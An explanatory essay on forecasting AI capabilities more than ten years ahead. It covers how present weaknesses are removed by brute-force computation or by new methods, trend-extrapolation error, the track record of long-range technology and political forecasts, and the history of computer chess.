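# Forecasting AI more than ten years ahead: how present weaknesses get removed

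## How a present weakness enters a long-range forecast

Long-range forecasting of artificial intelligence (AI) means estimating what AI systems will be able to do ten or more years from now. Economists do it to judge which jobs machines might take over, and AI researchers do it to judge how soon machines might match people at most mental work. A forecast that starts from what current systems do well and badly works tolerably for the next year, but over ten or twenty years such forecasts have often failed because the weaknesses kept disappearing. Engineers removed some of them by running known methods on more computing power. Others disappeared when somebody found a new method, at a date nobody had predicted.

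### Terms

The *forecast horizon* is the number of years between making a forecast and the date it is about. A forecast made in 2026 about 2040 has a horizon of fourteen years. "Long-range" here means a horizon of ten years or more.

A *weakness* is something AI systems do badly or cannot do at a given date, whatever the cause. In 2013, for example, chat programs could not pass for human in a typed conversation with a judge. A *limit* is a barrier that follows from mathematics, physics or missing information, and so holds for every system of a stated kind. For example, Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no computer program can work out, for every possible program, whether it will ever stop running. The *known-weakness assumption* is the premise, stated or unstated, that a present weakness will remain at the date being forecast. A planner makes this assumption by writing in 2026 that people will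 still do all the housework in 2045 because robots now fumble in cluttered rooms.

*Brute force* means removing a weakness by giving a known method more computation, data or search. Chess programs overtook the world champion largely this way, by searching more positions on faster machines. A *discovery* is a new method or insight that removes a weakness when a practical amount of extra computation alone was not removing it. In Go, programs stayed well below professional strength until researchers trained neural networks to judge positions. A *disruption* is an event that breaks the trend a projection rests on, by speeding progress up or slowing it down. A blockade that cut off the supply of advanced chips would be a disruption.

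It also helps to distinguish between what AI can do, what a product does and what people widely use. For example, Google announced in October 2010 that it had modified several Toyota Priuses to drive themselves, as the economist Carl Benedikt Frey and the machine-learning researcher Michael Osborne recount in *The Future of Employment* (2013). Thirteen years later, in *Generative AI and the Future of Work*, Frey and Osborne cited robotaxi trials from San Francisco to Shenzhen, but companies still ran most driverless vehicles in harbours, mines and warehouses. They attributed this partly to caution, because a driverless car's mistake can kill someone, while a made-up reference in an essay does little harm. The forecasts discussed here are about ability, meaning the best that any system can do. Sales and everyday use come later, after a delay that depends on price, law and risk.

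### The argument and its missing premise

Many sceptical forecasts about AI have the same form:

1. AI cannot do X today.
2. Y needs X.
3. Therefore Y will not happen by year T.

The conclusion follows from the two premises only if we add the known-weakness assumption, which is that AI will still be unable to do X in year T. Forecasters often leave this assumption out, perhaps because it is usually safe over short horizons.

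Frey and Osborne cite a forecast that had already failed when they wrote. In 2004 the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane held that computers would not take over driving in traffic. They wrote that a left turn against oncoming cars involves so many factors that it was hard to imagine discovering rules to replicate what a driver does. Six years later Google announced its self-driving cars. Levy and Murnane had a point about rules, since nobody ever wrote down a complete set, but they treated the limits of one method, programmers writing rules, as limits on what computers would do. Engineers made progress by collecting data on what human drivers did and having software learn from it.

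The second premise can fail too. In 2012, robots were poor at finding their way around by sight, but those made by Kiva Systems, a robotics company that Amazon bought that year, could still run errands in warehouses because they read their position from bar-code stickers on the floor. A forecaster who reasoned from the weakness might have wrongly concluded that robots would not do this work soon.

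The unstated assumption that a weakness will last matters more over longer horizons. If a weakness has a 10% chance of disappearing in any given year, it has an 81% chance of lasting two years and a 35% chance of lasting ten. A forecaster who never mentions how long the weakness will last is in effect assuming a 100% chance that it lasts ten years.

Sceptics can fairly reply that most interesting achievements need several things AI cannot yet do, and that their forecast holds if AI still lacks any one of them. If there are five such weaknesses, each with a 35% chance of lasting ten years, and they disappear independently, the chance that at least one survives is about 88%. But they may not be independent. One change of method can remove a whole group of weaknesses within a few years, as happened on a large scale in the past decade.

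### Three pictures of AI that went out of date

The researcher Ege Erdil argued against this way of forecasting in *What AI can currently do is not the story* (2025), published in the newsletter of Epoch AI, a group that studies AI trends. He accepted that extrapolation is often the more reliable way to predict progress on tasks that AI already does at some minimal level, but argued that it fails for tasks that AI cannot do at all or does very poorly. He expected most of the future economic gains to come from those tasks, and concluded that a forecaster who only extrapolates will dramatically underestimate AI's effect.

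One of his examples is Frey and Osborne's statement, in their 2013 paper, that what computers can do ultimately depends on a programmer's ability to write rules for every contingency. Deep learning, in which large neural networks learn from examples, overturned that within the decade. The example is only half fair to Frey and Osborne, because later in the same section they argued that learning from data was already removing this limit, and that engineers could automate almost any task given enough data, apart from a few "engineering bottlenecks".

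The known-weakness assumption is in the bottlenecks Frey and Osborne named, which were perception and manipulation, creative intelligence, and social intelligence. They thought computers were unlikely to replace people in jobs that depend on these "over the next decade or two". They estimated the chance of automation for 702 occupations from how much of each an occupation required, and concluded that 47% of US employment was at risk. Their evidence on social intelligence was the record of the Loebner Prize, an annual contest in which chat programs had so far failed to convince the judges that they were human. Their article for the Oxford Martin School, *Jobs will be automated, but not because of the latest Generative AI*, states the premise that computers might eventually do most tasks but humans would keep the advantage in those three areas.

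By 2023, some of the bottlenecks had eased more than others. Frey and Osborne judged that AI could now handle many on-screen social exchanges and creative work that recombines existing ideas, but they still thought handling objects in unstructured places was relatively safe from automation. In 2013 they had written that to make a subtle joke, a machine would need a store of knowledge comparable to a person's and a way of scoring the results. "We now have both", they wrote in 2023. They knew in 2013 what would remove the weakness but had no way of predicting when it would happen.

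Erdil next criticizes a view that became popular among economists after deep learning arrived. In November 2016, Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb argued in an essay in Harvard Business Review's *The Next Analytics Age* (2016) that machine intelligence is in essence a prediction technology. It would therefore lower the price of prediction and raise the value of human judgment, which people use together with predictions. They built their book *Prediction Machines* on this idea. They defined prediction broadly, as using existing data to fill in missing information, and stated in a later paper that recent progress was in this one aspect of intelligence and did not amount to general intelligence (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*). One of their examples was Gmail's Smart Reply, which offered three short answers to an incoming e-mail, though the user still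 had to pick one or write a reply.

The label "prediction" still applies to language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, because they learn by predicting the next word. But they can do much more than people thought a predictor could. Erdil complains that people who thought of AI this way expected better versions of the mid-2010s systems and were unprepared for machines that write essays and programs. In their 2016 essay, the three economists did acknowledge that people would recast some judgment tasks as series of predictions, but they didn't say how quickly this would happen.

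The last example comes from Andrew Ng, who led AI research at Baidu. Ng (2016), in *What Artificial Intelligence Can and Can't Do Right Now*, told executives that almost all recent progress was of one type, in which software takes an input A and quickly produces a simple response B. This technique, supervised learning, required many labelled examples, such as tens of thousands of hours of transcribed audio for a speech recogniser. Ng's rule of thumb was that AI could probably automate, now or soon, any mental task that takes a typical person less than a second of thought. Erdil points out that Ng's table of such abilities omits question answering, reading comprehension, image generation, programming and mathematics, which were the abilities that stood out by 2025.

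Ng was describing the present, as his title makes clear, and he allowed that a breakthrough might well come. The mistake was to use his table as a guide to 2025. James Hodson, writing in the same Harvard Business Review collection, did look five to ten years ahead. Six years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, he listed natural language understanding among the core problems where little progress had been made, and he expected the biggest business gains to come from getting the right information to the right people.

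Erdil chose these cases to make a point, so they don't show how often such forecasts fail. But the forecasts go wrong in much the same way. Somebody describes the method of the day quite accurately, and then the writer or the readers come to treat that as a description of AI in general. The abilities missing from Ng's table also arrived close together, which weakens the case for sceptics who expect five separate weaknesses to disappear one by one.

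### A ten-year estimate, worked through

The same premise can enter a forecast as a number. *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu 2025) estimates what AI would add to the US economy over ten years. The economist Daron Acemoglu circulated it as a draft in April 2024, before it appeared in a journal. It uses a version of Hulten's theorem, which here implies that the productivity gain equals the share of the economy's tasks that AI affects multiplied by the average cost saving on those tasks. Erdil gives rounded values for the inputs.

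| Input | Value | Does it hold AI's abilities fixed? |
|---|---|---|
| Share of US tasks, by wages, exposed to language models | about 20% | Yes. Researchers rated tasks in 2023, against the technology of the time |
| Share of exposed tasks worth automating | 23% | Yes. The figure comes from a 2024 study of what computer vision systems could do cost-effectively |
| Saving in labour cost on an automated task | about 30% | Yes. It reflects early evidence on existing tools |
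| Labour's share of the cost of these tasks | about 50% | No. This is a fact about the economy |

Multiplying the first two inputs gives the affected share of the economy, 0.20 × 0.23 = 4.6%. Multiplying the other two gives the saving on total cost, 0.30 × 0.50 = 15%. Multiplying these results, 0.046 × 0.15, gives about 0.7%. (Erdil gets 0.8% because he converts the 15% fall in cost into a 17.6% rise in productivity.) The abstract of the April draft, which Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) reproduces, gives an upper bound of 0.71%. That figure is for total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital. GDP can rise by more if firms also invest more, and MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* reports Acemoglu's estimate of the GDP gain as 1.1 to 1.6% over the decade.

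The formula multiplies its inputs together, so if improvements in AI raise any of them, the estimated gain rises in proportion. If 40% of tasks were exposed by the end of the decade, 60% of those were worth automating, and the cost saving were unchanged, the gain would be 3.6%, five times the original estimate. These numbers are invented and may be too high, but the original inputs are also a forecast, because they assume that exposure won't grow over ten years.

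Acemoglu had reasons to think present figures were a fair guide, or even a generous one. The early evidence on cost savings comes from tasks that are easy for AI to learn. He argued that many of the remaining tasks are hard to learn because the right decision depends heavily on context and there is no objective measure of success to learn from. AI should therefore save less on each of these tasks, so his expected gain is lower than the upper bound. MIT's account puts the expected gain at roughly 0.05% a year, or about half a percent over the decade.

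This is a serious argument because it names a cause that could persist, rather than just assuming that nothing changes. But it bears more on the third input than on the first two. It gives a reason why savings might be smaller on difficult tasks, and much less reason why the set of tasks within AI's reach should stay where researchers put it in 2023. Erdil calls the estimate reasonable for "LLMs, but better" (LLMs are large language models), and thinks that is the wrong technology to expect in ten years. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the paper claims to cover AI's effect on the whole economy yet leaves out the channels through which the effect could be largest. Neither objection shows that growth will be fast. Firms can be slow to use what AI can do, so Acemoglu's total could turn out about right even if his picture of the technology is wrong.

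### Telling brute force from discovery

A forecaster who gives up the known-weakness assumption has to ask what might remove a particular weakness. A simple test is whether the weakness shrinks, at a practical cost, when the same method is given more computation. If it does, brute force may be enough, and the forecaster can estimate a date from the price of computing. If it does not, either removing the weakness will take a discovery or the weakness reflects a limit.

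The phrase "at a practical cost" is important in that test. Suppose a system's error rate halves each time its developers use ten times more computation. Cutting the errors to a quarter takes a hundred times the computation, which a rich company might pay for. Cutting them to a thousandth takes about ten halvings, or ten billion times the computation. More computation does shrink the weakness, but nobody could afford to remove it that way.

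Frey and Osborne's 2023 article cites findings that offer a rough test of which weaknesses scale can remove. On college physics problems, AI rose from the 39th to the 96th percentile of human performance between OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which were released a few months apart. But the rate of human-like reasoning errors rose from 18% for GPT-3 to 33% for GPT-3.5 and 34% for GPT-4. These results suggest that scale helps with physics problems but not with the reasoning errors. Neither comparison isolates the effect of scale, since OpenAI also changed how it trained these models.

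Frey and Osborne concluded that larger models alone were unlikely to extend automation much further. They expected their bottlenecks of 2013 to persist for the foreseeable future "in the absence of major breakthroughs". The condition is honest, but it removes most of the content from a ten-year forecast, because readers need to know how likely a breakthrough is within ten years. By March 2025 Erdil could point to a jump in mathematical performance from test-time compute, the computation a model uses while answering. That jump combined the two routes, because developers found a new way to make extra computation useful and then used a lot of it. A negative result on the test therefore applies to the method tested and may not hold when the method changes.

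Missing information also gives a flat result. Anastassia Fedyk, writing in the Harvard Business Review collection, describes algorithms from the 1990s that learned to predict deaths from pneumonia and recommended sending patients with asthma home. Those patients had died less often in the hospital records because doctors had put them straight into intensive care, which the data did not account for. More computation on the same records would not have corrected the advice. This is a limit for systems that learn only from those records, but a hospital could remove it by recording who went to intensive care.

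### AI in December 2026

Programming and mathematics, both absent from Ng's table, are now among the things AI does best. Models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

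## How forecast error grows with the years ahead

Forecasts usually get worse as the horizon lengthens. For technologies whose costs have fallen steadily for years, we can calculate roughly how much worse. The typical error after twenty years is large even for these technologies, which should be easy to forecast because the forecaster only has to extend a trend.

### The error in extending a trend

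In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) worked out how large forecast errors should be and tested this on the price histories of 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels and Japanese beer. They started from a general version of Moore's law, in which a technology's cost falls by about the same percentage every year, so the logarithm of the cost falls in a straight line.

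Actual costs deviate from any such line, and Farmer and Lafond model the log cost as a *random walk with drift*. Each year it changes by a fixed amount, the drift, plus a random shock. The shock is permanent because next year's change starts from wherever this year's cost ended up, so the cost has no tendency to return to the old line.

Now suppose a forecaster takes the average of the last *m* yearly changes and extends it τ years ahead, so that τ is the forecast horizon. The forecast will be wrong for two reasons:

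- New shocks will arrive. Let K be the standard deviation of the yearly shocks, which is roughly their typical size. The squares of independent shocks add up, so after τ years they contribute K² × τ to the expected squared error.
- The forecaster has the slope slightly wrong, because an average of *m* noisy changes is itself noisy. The expected squared error in the slope is K²/m. The forecaster repeats that mistake for every year of the forecast, so it contributes K² × τ²/m.

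Adding the two gives the formula:

expected squared error = K² × (τ + τ²/m)

If K = 0.2, meaning that a typical shock moves the cost about 20% above or below where the trend would have put it, and *m* = 15, then the bracket at a ten-year horizon is 10 + 100/15, or 16.7. Multiplying by 0.04 gives 0.67, and the square root is 0.82. This error in the logarithm corresponds to a factor of about 2.3 in the cost itself. So about two times in three, the true cost will lie between the forecast divided by 2.3 and the forecast multiplied by 2.3.

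The table gives the typical error, as a factor, for other horizons and for a shorter record. The last column uses Farmer and Lafond's extended formula, in which an unusually good or bad year tends to carry over into the next.

| Horizon | 15 yearly changes | 5 yearly changes | 15 yearly changes, correlated shocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 10 years | 2.3 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 20 years | 3.9 | 7.4 | 6.3 |
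| 30 years | 6.7 | 18 | 13 |

Forecasting costs from total production instead of the date doesn't reduce the error much. In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) tested forecasts in which cost falls with each doubling of total production. Production of most things grows at a fairly steady rate, so the two methods tend to give similar results.

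### Why short records are a problem for AI

Error in the estimated slope contributes more than new shocks once the horizon τ is longer than the record *m*. With five yearly changes, error in the slope accounts for 80% of the expected squared error at twenty years. The accuracy of such a forecast therefore depends mostly on whether those five years were typical.

Many measures of AI progress are only a few years old, including the evaluation group METR's record of how long a software task AI can complete. Under the random-walk model, the many models released in those years don't make up for the short record. Replacing five yearly changes with sixty monthly ones makes each shock smaller but adds more of them, so the error at any given date is exactly the same. A longer span of years would reduce it. The average change also depends only on the first and last points in the record, so one unusual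 model at either end skews the whole forecast.

The five-year column is also too optimistic because it treats K as known. With a short record, K is a guess too. Farmer and Lafond's correction for this raises the expected squared error, measured against the estimated K, by a sixth when there are fifteen yearly changes and doubles it when there are five.

A K of 0.2 may be too low for AI. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster generally have noisier progress. They estimate K at 0.02 for milk, 0.24 for transistors, 0.38 for memory chips and 0.83 for DNA sequencing. With a K of 0.83 and a trend estimated from fifteen yearly changes, a ten-year forecast is typically off by a factor of about 30.

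A large error in forecasting a cost can be a small error in time when the cost is falling fast. The cost of a transistor fell by about 39% a year, so the typical ten-year error, a factor of 2.7, amounts to about two years of progress. Solar panels have a smaller typical error, a factor of 1.8, but their cost fell by only about 10% a year, so that error amounts to six years. If a fast trend continues, a forecaster can predict fairly well when it will reach a given level.

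### How the formula did against real prices

To test the formula, Farmer and Lafond chose a past year, fitted the model to the six years of prices leading up to it, and forecast up to twenty years ahead. They repeated this for every technology and every starting year the data allowed, which gave 6,391 forecasts.

The errors grew with the horizon roughly as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as they would be if each year's shock were independent of the last. Allowing shocks in neighbouring years to be correlated removed this discrepancy, so the last column of the table is probably a better guide than the first. Forecasts from longer records were more accurate, as one would expect if trends are fairly stable. Beyond eleven years, progress was slightly slower than forecast on average, though few of the price records were long enough to test this.

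The test excluded 13 of the original 66 technologies, including nuclear power and crude oil, because they showed no statistically significant improvement over the whole record. A forecaster at the time could not have known which ones to exclude. The test therefore measures the error for technologies that kept improving, and it may understate the risk that a trend stops.

### What the formula leaves out

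Farmer and Lafond do not model breaks in a trend, but their price histories contain several, so the measured errors include the effect of those breaks. They conclude that breaks are not large or common enough to make forecasting useless. This is good evidence about the average technology in their sample but weaker evidence about AI, where progress has depended partly on very fast growth in the computing power used for training. That growth could slow for reasons that do not show up in a series of past results.

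The formula also leaves out thresholds, and this omission matters more for the known-weakness assumption. The formula describes a quantity, such as a cost, that changes a little each year. But most questions about AI are about whether a system will be able to do something, and an ability may appear only when some quantity passes a threshold nobody knows in advance.

A forecaster can correctly predict the price of computing in 2040 and still be badly wrong about what people will do with it. Suppose that the computation a developer can afford doubles exactly every year, and that some ability needs between 100 and 10,000 times as much as developers can afford today. The ability could arrive at any time between seven and thirteen years from now. If somebody then finds a method that needs only a hundredth of the computation, the ability will arrive almost seven years earlier.

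### How often technology forecasts come true

Some researchers have tested forecasts of abilities directly. They checked old predictions that a device or technique would exist by a certain year and counted how many came true. For predictions made more than ten years ahead, the share that came true ranges from 14% to 76% or higher, and much of the difference comes from how the researchers scored the predictions.

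Kott and Perconti (2018) got the highest figure in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*. They took 81 predictions about ground warfare in 2020 from a handful of people writing in the 1990s, one of them a novelist. Ten senior US Army scientists judged the predictions in the fields they knew, making 637 assessments in all. A prediction counted as entirely true if anyone in a technologically developed country had a prototype that had passed its tests, a product on sale, or even an experimental system in use. The judges could also give partial credit.

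The average score was 0.76. Using two looser measures, Kott and Perconti found that 81% of the predictions scored at least half, and that 89% pointed to a line of research that was still active and promising. Their later paper for the NATO Defense College, *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (2025), put the accuracy at "76% or better, depending on how an accurate forecast is defined".

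Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, reviewed a 1967 list by the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of 100 innovations they thought very likely by 2000. Eight experts rated each forecast from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), and an average of 2 or lower counted as accurate. "Pervasive business use of computers" was among the best rated, and human hibernation was among the worst. About 80% of the forecasts in computing and communication were accurate by this measure, compared with fewer than half in every other field.

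Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher at the grantmaking organization Open Philanthropy, estimates that about 45% of the list came true overall. Kahn and Wiener seem to have expected 90 to 95%, he notes in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (2016). If so, they were hugely overconfident.

The lowest figure comes from Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*. They counted a forecast as successful only if the event happened within 30% of the forecast horizon on either side of the predicted date. Kott and Perconti report that 38 to 39% of the forecasts in that study succeeded at horizons of up to ten years, and 14% at longer ones.

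| Study | Horizon | What counts as right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kott and Perconti | 20–30 years | A tested prototype, a product or a trial system exists by the date, with partial credit | 76% |
| Albright | 33 years | Experts rate it, on average, as at least a good prediction that came true | about 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | 11 years or more | The event happens within 30% of the horizon either side of the date | 14% |

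Whether a prediction counts as right can depend on the scoring rule. In an invented example, somebody predicts in 2000 that a robot will be able to fold laundry by 2020, and the first such robot appears in 2008. Kott and Perconti would call the prediction right because the robot exists by 2020. Fye and colleagues would call it wrong because 2008 is outside their window of 2014 to 2026. If the robot first appeared in 2024, Kott and Perconti would call the prediction wrong, and Fye and colleagues would call it right.

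The first rule is more useful to a planner who wants to know whether machines will do a job by 2045, and the second is more useful to an investor who needs the date. Fye and colleagues found that experts were best at predicting whether an event would happen, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when.

All three studies found that forecasts about computing or information technology did better than others. In Kott and Perconti's set, predictions about sensing, command and electronic warfare averaged 0.87, against 0.65 for weapons, armour and vehicles. Albright's explanation is that computing and communication were already getting steadily cheaper and more capable in 1967, so the forecasters had a trend to follow. That fits Farmer and Lafond's results and is encouraging for anyone forecasting the price of computation, but it is less informative about abilities that do not yet follow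 any trend.

### The technologies nobody predicted

These scores also leave out technologies that arrived without anyone predicting them, because the researchers only checked a list of existing predictions. Such misses matter a great deal for AI, and the abilities missing from Ng's 2016 table are examples. Kott and Perconti acknowledge this omission and say that failing to foresee a technology is just as serious as predicting one that never comes.

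There is a little evidence on how accurate predictions are when they say things will stay the same. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared predictions by Americans with what happened later. Fewer than half of the predictions had come true or were on the way to doing so. Predictions that the status quo would continue were not significantly more accurate than predictions of change, and general technical expertise improved accuracy only slightly, if at all.

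The known-weakness assumption is a prediction that the status quo will continue. Forecasters tend to treat it as the default because it sounds more cautious than predicting a breakthrough. In Wise's sample, status quo predictions were no more accurate than predictions of change.

### Why old forecasts are hard to learn from

Muehlhauser asked, for Open Philanthropy, how much to rely on forecasts of ten years or more. He concluded in 2019 that it was difficult to learn much of value from past long-range forecasting exercises.

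Many of the forecasts are too vague to check. One, made in 1964, was that by 2000 automation would have advanced from menial robot services to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines". Muehlhauser asks whether a machine would count if it did well only on IQ tests, or if it beat people at chess. Others are precise, but the information needed to check them is missing or contradictory. For a 1967 forecast of how many Americans would be 14 or older in 2000, the checkers found two sources that disagreed substantially, one of which counted only people 15 and over.

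Forecasters also rarely said how confident they were. Someone who gets half their predictions right has done well if they gave each one a 50% chance, but badly if they gave each one 90%. Kahn and Wiener are unusual because we can at least guess what they expected.

It is also hard to tell how difficult the predictions were. We would need a simple baseline from the same date to judge this, such as a poll of educated people or an extension of the trend, and usually nobody recorded one. This is a problem for the 76% figure. Kott and Perconti note that a major weapons programme often takes around two decades from concept to first use, so some of the forecasts for 2020 may have described projects that engineers had already begun.

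Muehlhauser adds that most forecasters had little reason to try hard, since few exercises included a plan to check the results. When one method beat another, the study's design seldom made it possible to tell why. Even a well-run study's results may not apply to other kinds of questions. Open Philanthropy's forecasts, for example, were often about things with no past frequency to start from, and AI forecasters frequently have the same problem.

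*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018), a larger study commissioned from one of Fye's co-authors, extracted 769 forecasts with horizons of at least ten years from 16 reports on subjects such as population, energy and the economy, and was able to check 435 of them. They were too early about as often as they were too late. Surprisingly, forecasts for more than twenty years ahead were no less accurate than forecasts for ten.

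The scoring rule may explain part of this. Mullins used the same 30% window as Fye and colleagues, which allows three years either way on a ten-year forecast and nine years on a thirty-year one. Errors could therefore triple between those two horizons without changing the success rate. Muehlhauser warns against drawing major conclusions from the study, partly because it treats every forecast as a prediction of when something would first happen, which leads to odd verdicts in many cases.

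### Forecasts of politics over 25 years

Political forecasting provided better evidence. In 1988 and 1997, the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked small groups of forecasters how likely certain events were to happen within 5, 10 and 25 years. All these periods had ended by 2022.

Tetlock's 2005 book is a common source for the claim that experts do no better than chance beyond five years. Open Philanthropy's review points out that accuracy declined *towards* chance, and by less than Muehlhauser had first assumed. The book also included only a few ten-year forecasts and no 25-year ones, so it could not settle the question.

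*Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored the longer forecasts, which were about whether particular countries would openly become nuclear powers and whether particular borders would change. The team chose these subjects because they change slowly, which gives forecasters a fair chance. Over 25 years, about 12% of the nuclear questions and 23% of the border questions ended in a change.

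The Brier score is the squared gap between the probability a forecaster gave and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it did not). A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25. On the nuclear questions, specialists averaged 0.034 and non-specialists 0.057. When specialists thought it more likely than not that a country would go nuclear, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for non-specialists. A follow-up, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2023), found that the specialists kept this advantage whatever threshold a decision-maker might set for acting on a forecast.

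Expertise made no difference on borders. Specialists scored 0.097 and non-specialists 0.092, a gap that chance could easily produce. Both groups did better than someone who knew only how often borders would change. Errors grew with the horizon on both subjects, but 2.5 times faster for borders.

The number of years ahead is only part of what makes a forecast hard. Perhaps the nuclear questions were easier than the border questions because a weapons programme takes years and leaves signs that a specialist can recognize, whereas a border can move after a few weeks of fighting. If so, people forecasting AI might do better on weaknesses that more computing power can remove, because they can watch that power grow, than on weaknesses that need a discovery.

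The study was small, and Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge its faults. It had 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and only 15 of them counted as nuclear specialists. They spent about a minute on each country and could answer only in steps of ten percentage points, so 65% of answers were zero. The team also accepts that a sceptic could attribute the good results to easy questions in a calm period of history.

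Most of the forecasters who began with a probability of 10% or more raised it too little for longer periods. At a constant yearly risk, a 20% chance within five years becomes 67% within 25. Tetlock and colleagues think the forecasters may have stayed too close to their first answer. People forecasting AI could easily make the same mistake. They would reasonably expect a weakness to last five years but greatly overestimate its chance of lasting 25.

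The 1997 group also estimated the risk of nuclear war within ten years. The specialists put it at 5% and the non-specialists at 13%. No war came, so the specialists scored better. If one had, they would have scored worse, and by even more under a scoring rule that penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. People who give a rare event a low probability build up a good record until it happens, and so do people who predict every year that AI will keep its present weaknesses.

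## Removing a weakness with more computing power

In 1960 a chess program lost to a ten-year-old, and in 1997 another beat the world champion. Programmers had found the main method by about 1960, and much of the later improvement came from running it on faster machines. Chess is therefore a good case for studying how brute force works and how early a forecaster could have predicted the result.

### Simon's forecast and Dreyfus's objection

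In November 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted in a talk that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, unless the rules barred it from competing. He also expected a computer to prove an important new theorem and write music that critics admired within that time. Simon published the talk the next year with his colleague Allen Newell. They planned to reach championship-level chess with *heuristics*, rules of thumb for picking out the few moves worth examining, because they believed chess masters worked this way.

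The program they wrote with Cliff Shaw played poorly. Dreyfus (1965) reported in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* that the program lost its last official game, in October 1960, to a ten-year-old novice. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, had hired Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher, to assess its work on AI.

Dreyfus argued that a good chess player first "zeroes in" on a part of the board that looks promising or dangerous, apparently without checking the alternatives, and then "counts out", going through moves and replies one by one. Newell, Shaw and Simon themselves estimated that people consider far fewer than 100 positions before a move. Dreyfus concluded that human players rely on a background awareness of the whole board, while a program could only count out, and the number of positions grows exponentially with each move ahead.

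*What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (Muehlhauser, 2016) argues that critics often misrepresented Dreyfus. He wrote that, as of 1965, no program could play even amateur chess, but he did not write that no machine would ever beat a champion. He did put chess in a class of activities that digital computers could handle "to only a small extent", and he thought significant progress there would have to wait for an entirely different sort of computer.

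Muehlhauser thinks Dreyfus was largely right about the methods of the 1960s. He adds that Dreyfus often wrote "digital computer" when he meant a computer programmed with those methods. The economists who dismissed self-driving cars in 2004 also mistook the limits of one method for the limits of computers.

Dreyfus also noted some evidence in favour of brute force. He wrote in a footnote that programs without heuristics had done at least as well as programs with them wherever anyone had compared the two. Newell, Shaw and Simon's program for logic, which used heuristics, had proved 38 of 52 theorems. The logician Hao Wang's program, which used none, proved all 52 in under five minutes.

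In 1968 the Scottish chess master David Levy made a ten-year forecast by betting that no computer would defeat him by 1978. He won the bet, beating the program Chess 4.7 by 4½ points to 1½, but he lost one game, which Kenneth Regan's *Chess and Informatics* lists as the first that a computer ever won against a master. In 1989, 21 years after Levy made the bet, a machine called Deep Thought beat him 4–0.

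### How a chess program searches

A program that uses *game-tree search* tries every legal move, then every reply, and so on to a fixed depth. It scores each final position, for instance by counting the pieces, and works backwards, assuming that each side will choose its best move. Chess programmers call one move by one player a *ply*. A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, so looking three plies ahead means scoring 35 × 35 × 35, or 42,875, positions. Looking eight plies ahead means scoring about 2.25 trillion.

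*Alpha-beta pruning* gets the same answer with far less work. Suppose the program has found that move A leaves it a pawn ahead even after the opponent's best reply. It then tries move B, and the first reply it checks captures its queen. It can drop B without checking the other 34 replies, because the opponent can take the queen, which makes B worse than A. Newell and Simon were among several people who invented this independently, according to the Chess Programming Wiki's *Herbert Simon*.

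The program saves most when it checks the best moves first. It then needs to consider all 35 options for one player but only one good answer from the other, so the work grows 35-fold for every two plies, or about six-fold per ply (the square root of 35 is 5.9). Looking eight plies ahead then requires examining about 3 million positions. Real programs have to guess which moves are best, so they save somewhat less.

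Searching one ply deeper takes six times the computing power, which is about 2.6 doublings. If computers double in speed every two years, a program can search one ply deeper roughly every five years without any new ideas from its programmer.

### What an extra ply was worth

In the late 1970s, Ken Thompson measured how much a chess machine gains from searching one ply deeper. He used Belle, which he and Joe Condon had built at Bell Laboratories in 1977, according to the catalogue entry for the Computer History Museum's *Thompson (Ken) oral history* (2005). He made Belle play itself, with one copy searching a ply deeper than the other. The three-ply copy scored 4 points in 20 games against the four-ply copy, and the four-ply copy scored 5½ out of 20 against the five-ply copy. On the Elo scale, which converts expected scores into rating points, those gaps are about 240 and 170 points, though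 twenty games are too few to show that the second gap was really smaller.

In a second experiment, Thompson matched every depth from four to nine plies against every other. At the lower depths, each ply was worth about 250 rating points, or roughly 100 points for each doubling of speed. The gains shrank above a rating of about 2000, which is the level of a strong club player and well below the rating of about 2800 that world champion Garry Kasparov later reached. Games between copies of one program may also exaggerate the benefit of depth.

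Thompson could not tell where the curve would flatten out, but in the early 1980s he extended it anyway. Using calculations he later admitted were very rough, he guessed that a program searching 12 or 13 plies could compete for the world title. This was a good guess. The grandmaster Yasser Seirawan wrote in *The Implications of Kasparov Vs. Deep Blue* (Seirawan, Simon and Munakata, 1997) that IBM's Deep Blue could examine 200 million positions a second when it beat Kasparov. That is 36 billion positions in the three minutes allowed for an average move, enough for about 13 plies with ideal pruning.

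Thompson's guess also gave a rough date. Belle was searching eight plies by about 1980, and five more plies at five years each would take until about 2005. Programs on ordinary PCs had passed the best human players by 2005, according to *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*. The agreement is partly luck, because programmers had also improved the software. IBM reached that level eight years earlier by paying for hundreds of special chess chips working in parallel.

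Deeper search even removed weaknesses that seemed to come from a lack of ideas. In his 1974 thesis, the chess programmer Hans Berliner used an endgame position to argue that programs needed a global strategy. When entrants in the 1989 World Computer Chess Championship tried the position on their programs, every program solved it within twenty seconds by brute force, helped by tables of positions it had already examined.

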